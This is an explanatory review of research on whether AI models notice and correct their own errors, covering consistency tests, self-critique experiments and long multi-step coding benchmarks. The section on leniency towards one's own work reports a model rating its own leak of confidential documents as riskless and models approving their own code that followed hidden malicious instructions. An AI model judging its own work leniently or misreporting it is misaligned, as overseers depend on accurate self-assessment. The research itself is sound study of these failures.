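*Humanity's First Exam* was designed mainly to measure how consistent models are. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each varying the details of one task, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, in separate sessions and without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When credit required answering all four questions in a family correctly, four times each, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

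The stricter score is the chance that 16 answers, four drawn at random from the six tries at each question, are all correct. For a question that a model got right c times out of six, the chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for a family is the product over its four questions. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and fails the fourth once, it has 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. Its score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%. Rare failures thus weigh heavily, as they would for a company that runs the same task thousands of times.

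Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary office or programming work. The pattern of failures is more informative. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

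A model that answers the same question differently in two sessions has contradicted itself, but it can't detect this because neither session has a record of the other. Software can compare several answers, flag any disagreement and choose the most common answer.

The shop from the earlier example could do this with its function. Suppose the software has the agent write the function five times in separate sessions and runs each version on the March file. A version returns 200 euros if it includes the last day and 160 if it doesn't. The shop always wants 200, but it words its request in three ways, and the wording affects how often the agent understands it. The percentages in the second column are invented, and the others follow from them if the five versions are independent.

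| Wording of the request | Each version returns 200 | The five versions disagree | Most versions return 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to 31 March" | 70% | 83% | 84% |
| "until 31 March" | 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| "to 31 March inclusive" | 95% | 23% | 99.9% |

With the first wording, the check works well. The versions usually disagree, so the shop can see that something is unclear, and the majority is right more often than a single version. With "until", the agent nearly always leaves out the last day. All five versions then return 160 about three times in four, and the majority vote is almost always wrong, even though a single version is occasionally right. The software also can't distinguish the second case from the third, because both produce disagreement 23% of the time. Mündler and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2023, and Tan and colleagues later called this kind of mistake a self-consistent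 error.

Such errors may account for most of the mistakes that remain in a very consistent model. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on *Humanity's First Exam*, was wrong on 2.2% of single tries and had a 2.1% chance of failing a question four times out of four. Nearly all of its errors were therefore on questions that it got wrong every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, the figures were 31.3% and 16.4%, so repeating a question it had got wrong would often have produced a correct answer that contradicted the first. For GPT-6.2 Sol, in second place, they were 2.7% and 1.6%, a ratio between those of the other two models. A model can also give four different wrong answers, which a comparison would still reveal, but the published scores don't distinguish this from giving the same wrong answer four times.

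Changing the question can expose an error that repeating it does not. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the four-question families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and got the other three right every time. The variation can be simple. The shop could run its function for the sales from 31 March to 31 March, and the faulty version would return 0 even though the file lists an order of 40 euros that day.

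## Experiments on correcting single answers

A model that detects a mistake still has to produce a better answer, and a second attempt can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Researchers have tested self-correction mostly by asking models to reconsider single answers to questions about mathematics, reading or general knowledge.

### The dispute over self-criticism

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models gave better answers after criticising and rewriting their first ones. With one such method, RCI prompting, scores rose by about 7% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and by about 15% on CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of such a procedure in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In one, the software compared each answer with the correct one and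 stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of criticism.

| Model and test | First answer | Software stops at the right answer | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
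| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A model needs hardly any skill at self-correction to reach 89.7%. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that learns its answer is wrong and gets two more tries will find the right one half the time by guessing among the four remaining options. Guessing alone would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself, it lost almost half its score on the same questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards a wrong option. They also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, which affected the size of the loss but never produced a gain. Some of the losses are too small to mean much, since these models answered only 200 questions per test, so a single question changes the score by half a percentage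 point.

They found that a poorly specified first prompt was another source of apparent gains in Self-Refine. On a task that required text containing a given list of words, the published score rose from 44% to 67% after self-correction. When the first prompt stated the requirements properly, the model scored 81.8% at once, and the same self-correction procedure lowered this to 75.1%. Having copies of a model criticise one another helped, but less than a simple vote. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, scored 83.0%, while the most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time.

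The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which traced several well-known successes to the use of correct answers or to poor first prompts, reached a more qualified conclusion than the title of the 2023 paper. It found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks, except where checking is much easier than answering. A model that lists politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately. Correction also works with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples. Models can usually improve an answer once they have reliable feedback, so the survey identifies producing that feedback as the bottleneck.

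### When a second attempt pays

Whether revision helps also depends on how often the model was right in the first place. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the change in accuracy as

(1 − a) × r − a × h

where a is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Two Llama models illustrate this. Both repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), spoiled 19.1% of its right answers on GSM8K but still gained 25.5 percentage points, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. The larger one, with 70 billion, spoiled just 5.4% of its right answers on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It lost 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers had been right.

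The large gain probably has the same cause as the one in Self-Refine. The same small Llama model got 82% on GSM8K at the first attempt in another benchmark, CorrectBench, so Zhang's score of 17.4% suggests that Zhang obtained or read the first answers incorrectly. A second attempt lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of test and model, which covered 29 open-weight models, and in 20 of the 28 combinations that used reading questions. Eleven models also received five different requests to revise their answers to the reading questions. All five requests lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while forceful instructions to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

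Results on CorrectBench are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presented CorrectBench at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and used it to compare eleven correction methods. The table shows average scores across several models for some of these methods, with plain step-by-step reasoning for comparison. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and AQUA tests mathematics.

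| Method | Outside information | GPQA | AQUA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | none | 18.6% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | none | 16.5% | 60.2% | 92.0% |
| RCI prompting | none | 20.0% | 67.1% | 87.0% |
| Self-Refine | none | 40.7% | 69.5% | 91.7% |
| CoVe | none | 37.4% | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reflexion without tools | none | 19.3% | 48.3% | 67.6% |
| Reflexion with tools | yes | 26.9% | 68.2% | 89.9% |
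| RARR | yes | 36.8% | 66.8% | 88.9% |

In CoVe, the model writes questions to test its draft, answers them and revises the draft. RARR looks for evidence in outside sources. Reflexion shows most clearly how much outside information can matter. It lowered the GSM8K score by 19 points without tools and raised it by 3 points with them. But CoVe and Self-Refine produced gains without any outside information, which is hard to reconcile with the results from 2023.

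Part of the difference comes from the baseline. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning did about as well as CoVe. On GPQA, plain answers averaged below 25%, the score expected from guessing among the test's usual four options, so the first prompt may again have been poor. Neither explanation accounts for the AQUA result, where CoVe beat both plain answers and step-by-step reasoning by about 10 points. However, each test used only about 100 questions.

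Tie and colleagues also found that, on three of the hardest tests, CoVe corrected 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. By Zhang's formula, CoVe at these rates helps a model that is right less than about 84% of the time and harms one that is right more often. For RARR, which corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, the threshold is about 91%. A model that is already right 95% of the time would need a method that spoils fewer right answers, unless CoVe or RARR has better rates on easier questions.

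This fits the small benefit that strong models got. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers class as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1, stayed close to its first score on most tests. The reasoning model QwQ-32B improved on most of them, but its first scores were low on several, including 20% on a programming test.

### The same error in two places

Self-Correction Bench can distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge to see an error from one that has the knowledge but doesn't use it, which none of the experiments above can do. It does this by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. In the simplest case, Tsui plants the reply "The answer is 3" to the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?"

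The blind spot is the share of its ability to correct that a model loses when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly answered 65.2% of school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own response. Its blind spot is 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97%. A value of zero means the error's position makes no difference, and a negative value means the model corrects its own errors more often than the user's.

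In the 2026 version of the paper, the blind spot averages 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The next table gives their average accuracy. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in each response before letting the model continue.

| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's response | The same, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
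| 1,313 school mathematics problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder problems with errors from real model output | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct many of these errors, but did so only after one of these words was added. Every item contained an error, so the experiment didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The damage that forceful requests caused in Zhang's experiment suggests that this needs testing before anyone adds the word to every response.

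Two commercial models on which this test could be run also had a blind spot, of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 (released in 2025). Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own response.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in collections of example answers used to train models. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none. In two collections of working written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write or rate example answers tend to prefer polished ones, so training data rarely includes answers that start wrong and then recover. To test this explanation, he trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that include corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. The tests were about mathematics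 but more than 98% of these examples were not, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than mathematical knowledge.

He also found signs of the effect in the internal activations of two small models. He measured how the activations differed between the two positions of the same error, and subtracted this difference while the model was processing an error in its own response. This raised the share of school mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, whereas a random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" barely shifts the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

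The results are much weaker for errors that models made naturally. When Tsui presented three small models' wrong answers as the user's, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which are errors they could have caught but didn't. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the remaining 90% or so, in which case changing the error's position or adding "Wait" would not help. The 64.5% figure shows that the blind spot exists, but it doesn't estimate how many real errors a model would correct without it.

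### What reasoning models change

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever working led to correct answers. This can reward working in which the model makes a false start and then recovers. Tsui found little or no blind spot in these models and in most models trained on their output. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's working solved 91.6% of the school mathematics problems when the error was its own and 88.9% when it was the user's. Before this training, the model's blind spot on these problems was 69%.

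This seems to conflict with *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a study of how reasoning models reconsider their answers. The researchers collected 3,427 pieces of working from each of eight reasoning models, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics tests. Another language model marked every place where an answer to the problem appeared, and the text between one answer and the next counted as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer already given, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

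The 2% is a share of all reflections, most of which follow an answer that is already right. Measuring how well the models repair mistakes requires looking only at cases where the first answer was wrong, as the last column of this table does using the published scores. That column gives a net figure, because some right answers became wrong.

| Model and test | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) |
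|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |

Both models corrected about two-thirds of their mistakes on MATH-500, the easiest of the five tests, but very few on the competition problems of AIME 2025. The exact shares are uncertain because human checkers found about 6% of the marked answers faulty, but the difference between the tests is large.

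The two studies also measure different things. Kang and colleagues count only what happens after the first complete answer. If a model writes "no, that should be 7" halfway through a calculation and then reaches the right result, they treat the correction as part of the first answer. In the other study, a model has no blind spot if it corrects its own errors as often as the user's, even if it corrects few of either. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's working had almost no blind spot, but it reached the right answer to only 49.1% of the harder problems when the error was the user's and 48.9% when the error was its own.

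Finally, the models in Tsui's tests had not made the planted errors themselves. A reasoning model gives its first answer after thousands of tokens of working, so if that answer is wrong, whatever misled the model is probably still misleading it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found a similar pattern across models. According to the summary in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors were deeper.

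Although reflections repair few errors, training on them can still help, mostly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions cut off after the first appearance of an answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Increasing the share of examples with a genuine correction from none to all made no clear difference. In either case, the answer after a wrong one was right only 4% to 6% of the time. This need not contradict Tsui's training result, because his models learned to act on errors they could already recognise, while Kang's models had just failed to solve the problem.

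Reflection has some value. Stopping Qwen3 8B at its first answer cut its token use by 30% but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Leniency towards one's own work

A company may also ask a model whether its work is good enough. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, judge the same work differently depending on where it appears. In one condition, the model wrote a code change and rated it in the same response or the next one. In the other, the model rated the same change in a new conversation, where it appeared in a user's message.

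The models rated work more favourably when it was in their own part of the conversation, and the inflation was greater for wrong code than for right code. The researchers measured the probability that a change that passed the project's tests got a higher rating than one that failed. This was 0.99 when the models gave their ratings in a new conversation, 0.92 when they gave them in their next response and 0.89 when they gave them in the same response. These scores are much better than those in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, where models could barely distinguish right from wrong versions of the same work. Here the models rated solutions to different problems, so part of their success may come from recognising which problems were hard.

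Some shifts were extreme. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked in a new conversation, but as 0 when asked after it had leaked them itself. Equally large shifts toward a stricter rating were five to ten times less common. In one coding test, the models had written changes that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. A model was five times more likely to approve such a change when it appeared in the model's own turn than when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

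Telling a model in a new conversation "you wrote this" usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. In the coding tests, the bias mostly disappeared when the researchers put another model's code into the rating model's part of the conversation. The models therefore seem to respond to something about work they actually produced. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of other people's code could miss the problem. Letting the models reason longer before rating did not reliably reduce the bias.

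In Tsui's experiment, by contrast, text that the model hadn't written did produce a large effect. But his models were continuing a response without being asked for an assessment, while these models had to give a rating. A model may need both a reason to stop and some distance from its own work. The rating experiments used short exchanges, so it is unclear how strong the bias is after hours of work.

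Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* reports on a study in which Liangming Pan and colleagues had six models refine translations, other texts and mathematical answers through several rounds of self-criticism. All six overrated their own output, and this bias grew with each round. The wording often became easier to read without the content improving. Larger models were less biased.

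### Confidence as an error signal

If a model's confidence dropped when it was wrong, software could accept its confident answers and request a second attempt only for the others. Zhang tested a version of this idea by training a small program to decide whether to request a revision, using only measures of the first answer, such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5 7B on the yes-or-no reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the program left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that he tuned every program on separate questions from those he tested it on.

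Low confidence may also mean that a question is too hard for the model, in which case a second attempt will be wrong as well. This would fit the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that stated confidence did not help predict which errors a model could correct.

High confidence does not guarantee a correct answer either. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, stated a confidence of at least 90% in most of its wrong verdicts on contradictions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found that the confidence of six frontier models did not match how often they were right, and it cites work from 2026 that found agents overconfident on tasks with many steps. It also compared the models' explanations of their mistakes with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanations did not always match the other two. A model may therefore give a user a convincing explanation of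 a mistake and still make the same mistake in a new session.

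## Experiments on long coding work

In long coding work, each task starts from the code left by the previous one, so the agent relies on its own earlier work, including any errors. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026, one by Amazon and one by Tencent, measure how often agents leave errors in this code and what happens to their later work.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built Amazon's benchmark, BOBA-Bench, from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made, and their tests for that change serve as the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the specifications from these tests without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies then checked each specification against the tests, and it stayed in the benchmark only if all three accepted the same wording.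 In every chain, the developers' original changes pass all the hidden tests.

The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code it left after the previous request. After each submission, hidden tests check the new request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the results or that the requests form a chain, and it receives the next request whether or not the tests pass. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

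A chain counts as complete if the code passes every hidden test after the twentieth request, so an agent can make a mistake and repair it later. A stricter measure also requires the code for each request to be correct when the agent submits it, with no regressions (changes that break something that worked before). The table gives both measures and the share of requests that the agents completed within the chains.

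| Model | Chains complete | Chains complete, stricter measure | Requests completed inside chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 74.2% |
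| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 66.2% |

On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, and a little over 39% by the stricter measure. According to Cuadron and Gupta, the same agents complete 95% of requests given one at a time.

The figures in the last column (66% to 84%) are lower than the 95% because, inside a chain, a request counts as completed only if the agent also repairs any earlier tests that are still failing. If an agent misses request 5, never repairs it and gets everything else right, requests 5 to 20 all count as not completed, and the agent scores 4 out of 20 for a single mistake. Across the ten models, at least one hidden test was failing after 27% of the requests. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had only left an earlier failure in place. New failures occurred in 8.6% of requests.

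### How small failure rates add up

If an agent fails each request with probability p, and the failures are independent, the share of 20-request chains without any failure is

(1 − p)^20

| Failure rate per request | Chains without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 6% | 29% |

The measured rates lie in the lower part of this table. When everything earlier in a chain was correct, Claude Opus 5.5 failed about 3% of requests and Claude Opus 4.8 about 6%. The formula uses each model's rate to predict its result on the stricter measure to within three percentage points, though always slightly too high. For every model, the failure rate was at least as high in the last five requests of a chain as in the first five.

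An agent that succeeds on 95% of single requests can therefore have a strict score of 39% on chains, even if it doesn't get worse along the way. A company that wants nine out of ten such chains to be free of mistakes needs an agent that fails only about one request in 200.

The formula treats all requests as equally hard, which they are not. On the first attempt, 44 of the chains were completed by none of the ten models and 46 were completed by all ten. If the models had failed independently, both numbers would have been below one. When two models failed in the same chain, their first failures were on the same request 45% of the time, compared with an expected 5%. Different models therefore tend to fail on the same requests, which may make a second model less likely to catch what the first one missed.

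Compounding explains how often a chain picks up an error, but not why the error remains. Of the hidden tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Something broke in 1,697 of the 2,800 first attempts, and only 360 of these ended with every test passing. An agent that noticed its mistakes could fail as often per request and still complete most chains.

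### Building on an unnoticed mistake

In a chain, an agent works on code that it wrote itself and that may be wrong. Cuadron and Gupta separated these two conditions. They first had agents attempt the same request starting from the developers' code and from their own. Both versions had passed the hidden tests for all earlier requests, and the agents could retry each earlier request until their code passed. Across eleven models, the success rate on the agent's own code averaged 1 percentage point lower than on the developers' code, with differences ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, succeeded 95.9% of the time on its own code and 96.5% on the developers'.

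Verified agent code is therefore nearly as good a base as human code. But the comparison leaves out the points that an agent could not reach with everything verified, even with retries. It covers between 118 and 131 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, and the missing ones are probably among the hardest.

The researchers then let five models continue after a silent miss, as if the request had passed. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, which excluded tests that were already failing. On average, the models failed the next request 27% of the time, compared with 9% after a verified request.

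Suppose the shop from the earlier example next asks for a monthly report, and the agent builds it on the function that leaves out the last day. The report's totals will be wrong even if its layout and arithmetic are flawless.

However, part of the increase is because the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta checked how often each one failed the same requests when it started from the developers' code.

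| Model | Failure after a verified request | Failure after a silent miss | Same requests as after the miss, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The difference between the last two columns is the better estimate of how much the unnoticed mistake hurts performance. It is about 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The difference for Fable 5 is within the margin of error.

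Even when the next request did not touch the code of the missed one, the difference was between 14 and 26 points, which new code calling faulty old code would not explain. These estimates rest on few cases and have wide margins. If they hold up, either the damage can spread through indirect connections between parts of a program, or the state of the code misleads the agent in some other way.

Success also fell as unrepaired mistakes accumulated. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of requests that built on no earlier failures and 78.1% of those that built on three or more. For Claude Opus 5, the rate fell from 95.8% to 61.1%. These figures overstate the effect of each extra mistake, because chains with many failures were already going badly.

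### Breaking what already worked

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure included a regression. The agent had usually broken a feature it had built earlier in the chain. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature passed all its own tests and only older behaviour broke, so a user who tried only the new feature would have accepted the work.

Cuadron and Gupta traced one such case, chosen for its clarity, in a project called Cleo. Request 8 asked for three decorators, short markers that a programmer writes above a function, which here turn the function into a command. Two of them also had to work when used alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol implemented this correctly. Request 9 asked for the decorators to work in combination. In its new conversation, the agent looked for older behaviour to preserve. The latest change to the project was its own work on request 8, and when it saw that this change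 had only just introduced the decorators, it concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve".

The agent redesigned the decorators, checked that the combination worked, ran the project's visible tests and submitted. The new hidden test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and stayed broken for the rest of the chain. The agent had asked the right question, but it could see only the code from the earlier request in the project's history, not the request itself, so it mistook a requirement for an accident. Five of the ten models passed request 9 on their first attempt, so the failure was avoidable.

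### The quality of the hidden tests

All of these figures depend on tests that can be wrong or too strict. The developers wrote the tests for their own code, and a model then had to write specifications covering everything the tests require. No person has yet reviewed those specifications. Cuadron and Gupta had a model examine the 4,787 requests in which something newly failed, and a second model re-ran the doubtful cases. This review attributed the failure to the test in 795 of the 4,787 requests (17%), because the test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

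If all those verdicts are right, a measured failure rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 4.2%, and 43% of chains would be free of failures rather than 36%. That would weaken the result but not reverse it. However, in 96% of the 4,787 cases, another model or another attempt passed the same request from a correct starting point, so nearly all of the requests could be satisfied.

The projects are small. Half had no more than 424 lines of code when their first chain began. Agents may have more to break in larger projects, but they may also find more existing tests that detect errors. The series of dependent requests are also short. In a typical chain of twenty requests, the longest series in which each request uses something an earlier one introduced has about six links.

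Some models may also have seen these projects in training. When given the beginning of a developer's change, three Claude models, including the leader, reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14% to 19% of samples. They did not complete measurably more chains in the projects they had memorised, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a moderate advantage.

### One feature in one long session

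Agents in BOBA-Bench start every request without memory of the earlier ones. In *FeatureArc*, a benchmark by Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, an agent keeps the same session throughout. The benchmark covers 73 features from 53 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each feature grows in 2 to 10 stages, 3.6 on average. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a task, the second adds one that also waits for the task to finish, and the third lets the task take files as input.

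The stages are also larger, with a median of 426 lines in the developers' own change, compared with 73 for a BOBA-Bench request. As in BOBA-Bench, the agent gets one specification at a time, and the evaluators run hidden tests after each stage without telling the agent the result. After the last stage, they run a separate set of hidden tests on the whole feature.

Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages but 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst, with 52.1% and 17.8%. Checking only the last stage would have hidden much of this gap. In 69 of the 273 runs where the agent passed the last stage's tests, the feature as a whole did not work.

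Here too, agents did not get steadily worse as long as they had passed every earlier stage. Their pass rate in later stages stayed between 67% and 78%, averaging 70%. Multiplying this by the 62.7% pass rate for first stages predicts that agents would complete 44% of two-stage features, and they completed 44.4%. The same calculation predicts 15% for five stages, but agents completed only 1.5% of features with five or more stages, or two runs. Something beyond compounding failures therefore made these features hard, but there were too few of them to tell what.

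Agents passed the next stage's tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Part of this gap would exist even if errors never carried over, because good agents pass more stages of every kind and some features are hard throughout. When the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%. This comparison controls for differences between features, but not between agents.

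The gap is much wider than in BOBA-Bench, perhaps because every stage extends the same feature. In BOBA-Bench, only 29% of requests use something the previous request introduced.

An inherited defect is an error left by earlier work that makes later work fail. In *FeatureArc*, inherited defects were the sole cause of 47% of the failures in later stages and a partial cause of another 26%. Regressions were rare by comparison. Of the runs in which every stage passed its own tests for new behaviour, 7.3% ended with some of that behaviour broken. Shorter chains offer fewer chances for regressions, and an agent that still has its earlier requests in the session may be less likely to undo the work it did for them.

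### How often agents notice

The Tencent team also examined whether agents noticed their earlier errors. Three models read the logs and judged, for each stage that followed a failed one, whether the agent missed the earlier error, noticed it without repairing it, or repaired it. The agent missed the error in 94.9% of these stages. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Of the 525 runs with a failed stage, only 14 ended with the whole feature working.

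Agents hardly worked differently after failing a stage. Most made slightly more tool calls, but the share used for testing stayed about the same. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, used 15.0% of its calls for tests after a failed stage and 15.3% after a passed one.

A person labelled 60 of these stages without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with them on 56. One of the three judges, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents under test. It had the lowest share of missed errors, 90.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 99.0%. The ranking of the agents on this measure therefore deserves little weight, but a single judge could not have produced the overall result, because each label was the judges' majority verdict.

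The 94.9% applies only to errors that the agent's own checks had missed. Rahman and colleagues studied complete logs of agent runs and found that software agents often recover from mistakes because test results and error messages reveal what the agents missed in their reasoning.

Agents repaired 34 of the 50 errors they noticed, which suggests that noticing errors is harder than fixing them. But the errors they noticed may also be easier to fix, so this repair rate may not hold for the rest. In BOBA-Bench, too, agents repaired more of their errors when they received a message that verification had failed, but most errors remained after one attempt.

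### Fresh conversations and long ones

In *FeatureArc*, long sessions did little to explain why agents overlooked errors, although the harness has to shorten the history once it outgrows the context window. Among stages of similar length, success rates differed by 5 to 6 points depending on whether the harness had shortened the history. When all earlier work had been correct, agents passed 75.0% of stages if the specifications so far totaled 1,500 to 3,000 words, and 68.6% if they totaled 8,000 words or more. Both differences are small compared with the 48-point difference between stages that followed a passed stage and stages that followed a failed one.

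Starting a new conversation was not enough to make the agents notice errors in existing code either. Cuadron and Gupta took the code as it stood after a silent miss and gave the next request to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 failed that request about as often as when they continued the old conversation, and Fable 5 failed it 4 points more often. Nobody had asked the agents to look for earlier errors, so a fresh copy might do better if asked to review the code.

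Losing the earlier conversation may even be harmful. In a previous version of the experiment, a single conversation ran through the whole chain. The table shows the share of chains in each model's first attempt in which every request was right when the agent submitted it.

| Model | One conversation for the chain | A fresh conversation for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.7% | 36.4% |
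| GPT-6 Astra | 52.1% | 36.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.2% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9% | 32.5% |

All four models did better when they could see their earlier requests. The two sets of runs differ in some settings and scoring details, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The improvement is consistent with the Cleo case, where the agent probably would not have discarded the requirements of request 8 if it could still have seen them. A harness that opens a new conversation for each task could reduce this risk by passing along the earlier specifications.

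Giving agents a task in pieces does not by itself lower their success rate. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Titov (2026) had agents solve 700 existing programming tasks in several steps, which roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change the share of tasks solved. Tencent's researchers also split single requests into stages when they first tried to build their benchmark. The stages behaved largely like independent tasks, so the researchers used project histories instead, where later changes depend on earlier ones.

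Other benchmarks with dependent steps also report low scores. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 software projects of 5 to 15 steps. Each step is a request that takes several hours and builds on the agent's own code. The best model solved 18.5% of the projects, and 38 were not solved by any model. Outside programming, *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects that involve many web applications. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a whole project than on the same subtasks in isolation, and none completed a project. These scores don't distinguish losses caused by unnoticed errors from losses on steps that were too hard.

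### Why a passing self-test says so little

In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Yet submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, almost as often as submissions overall (8.6%). Of the silent misses, 59% followed a test run without failures.

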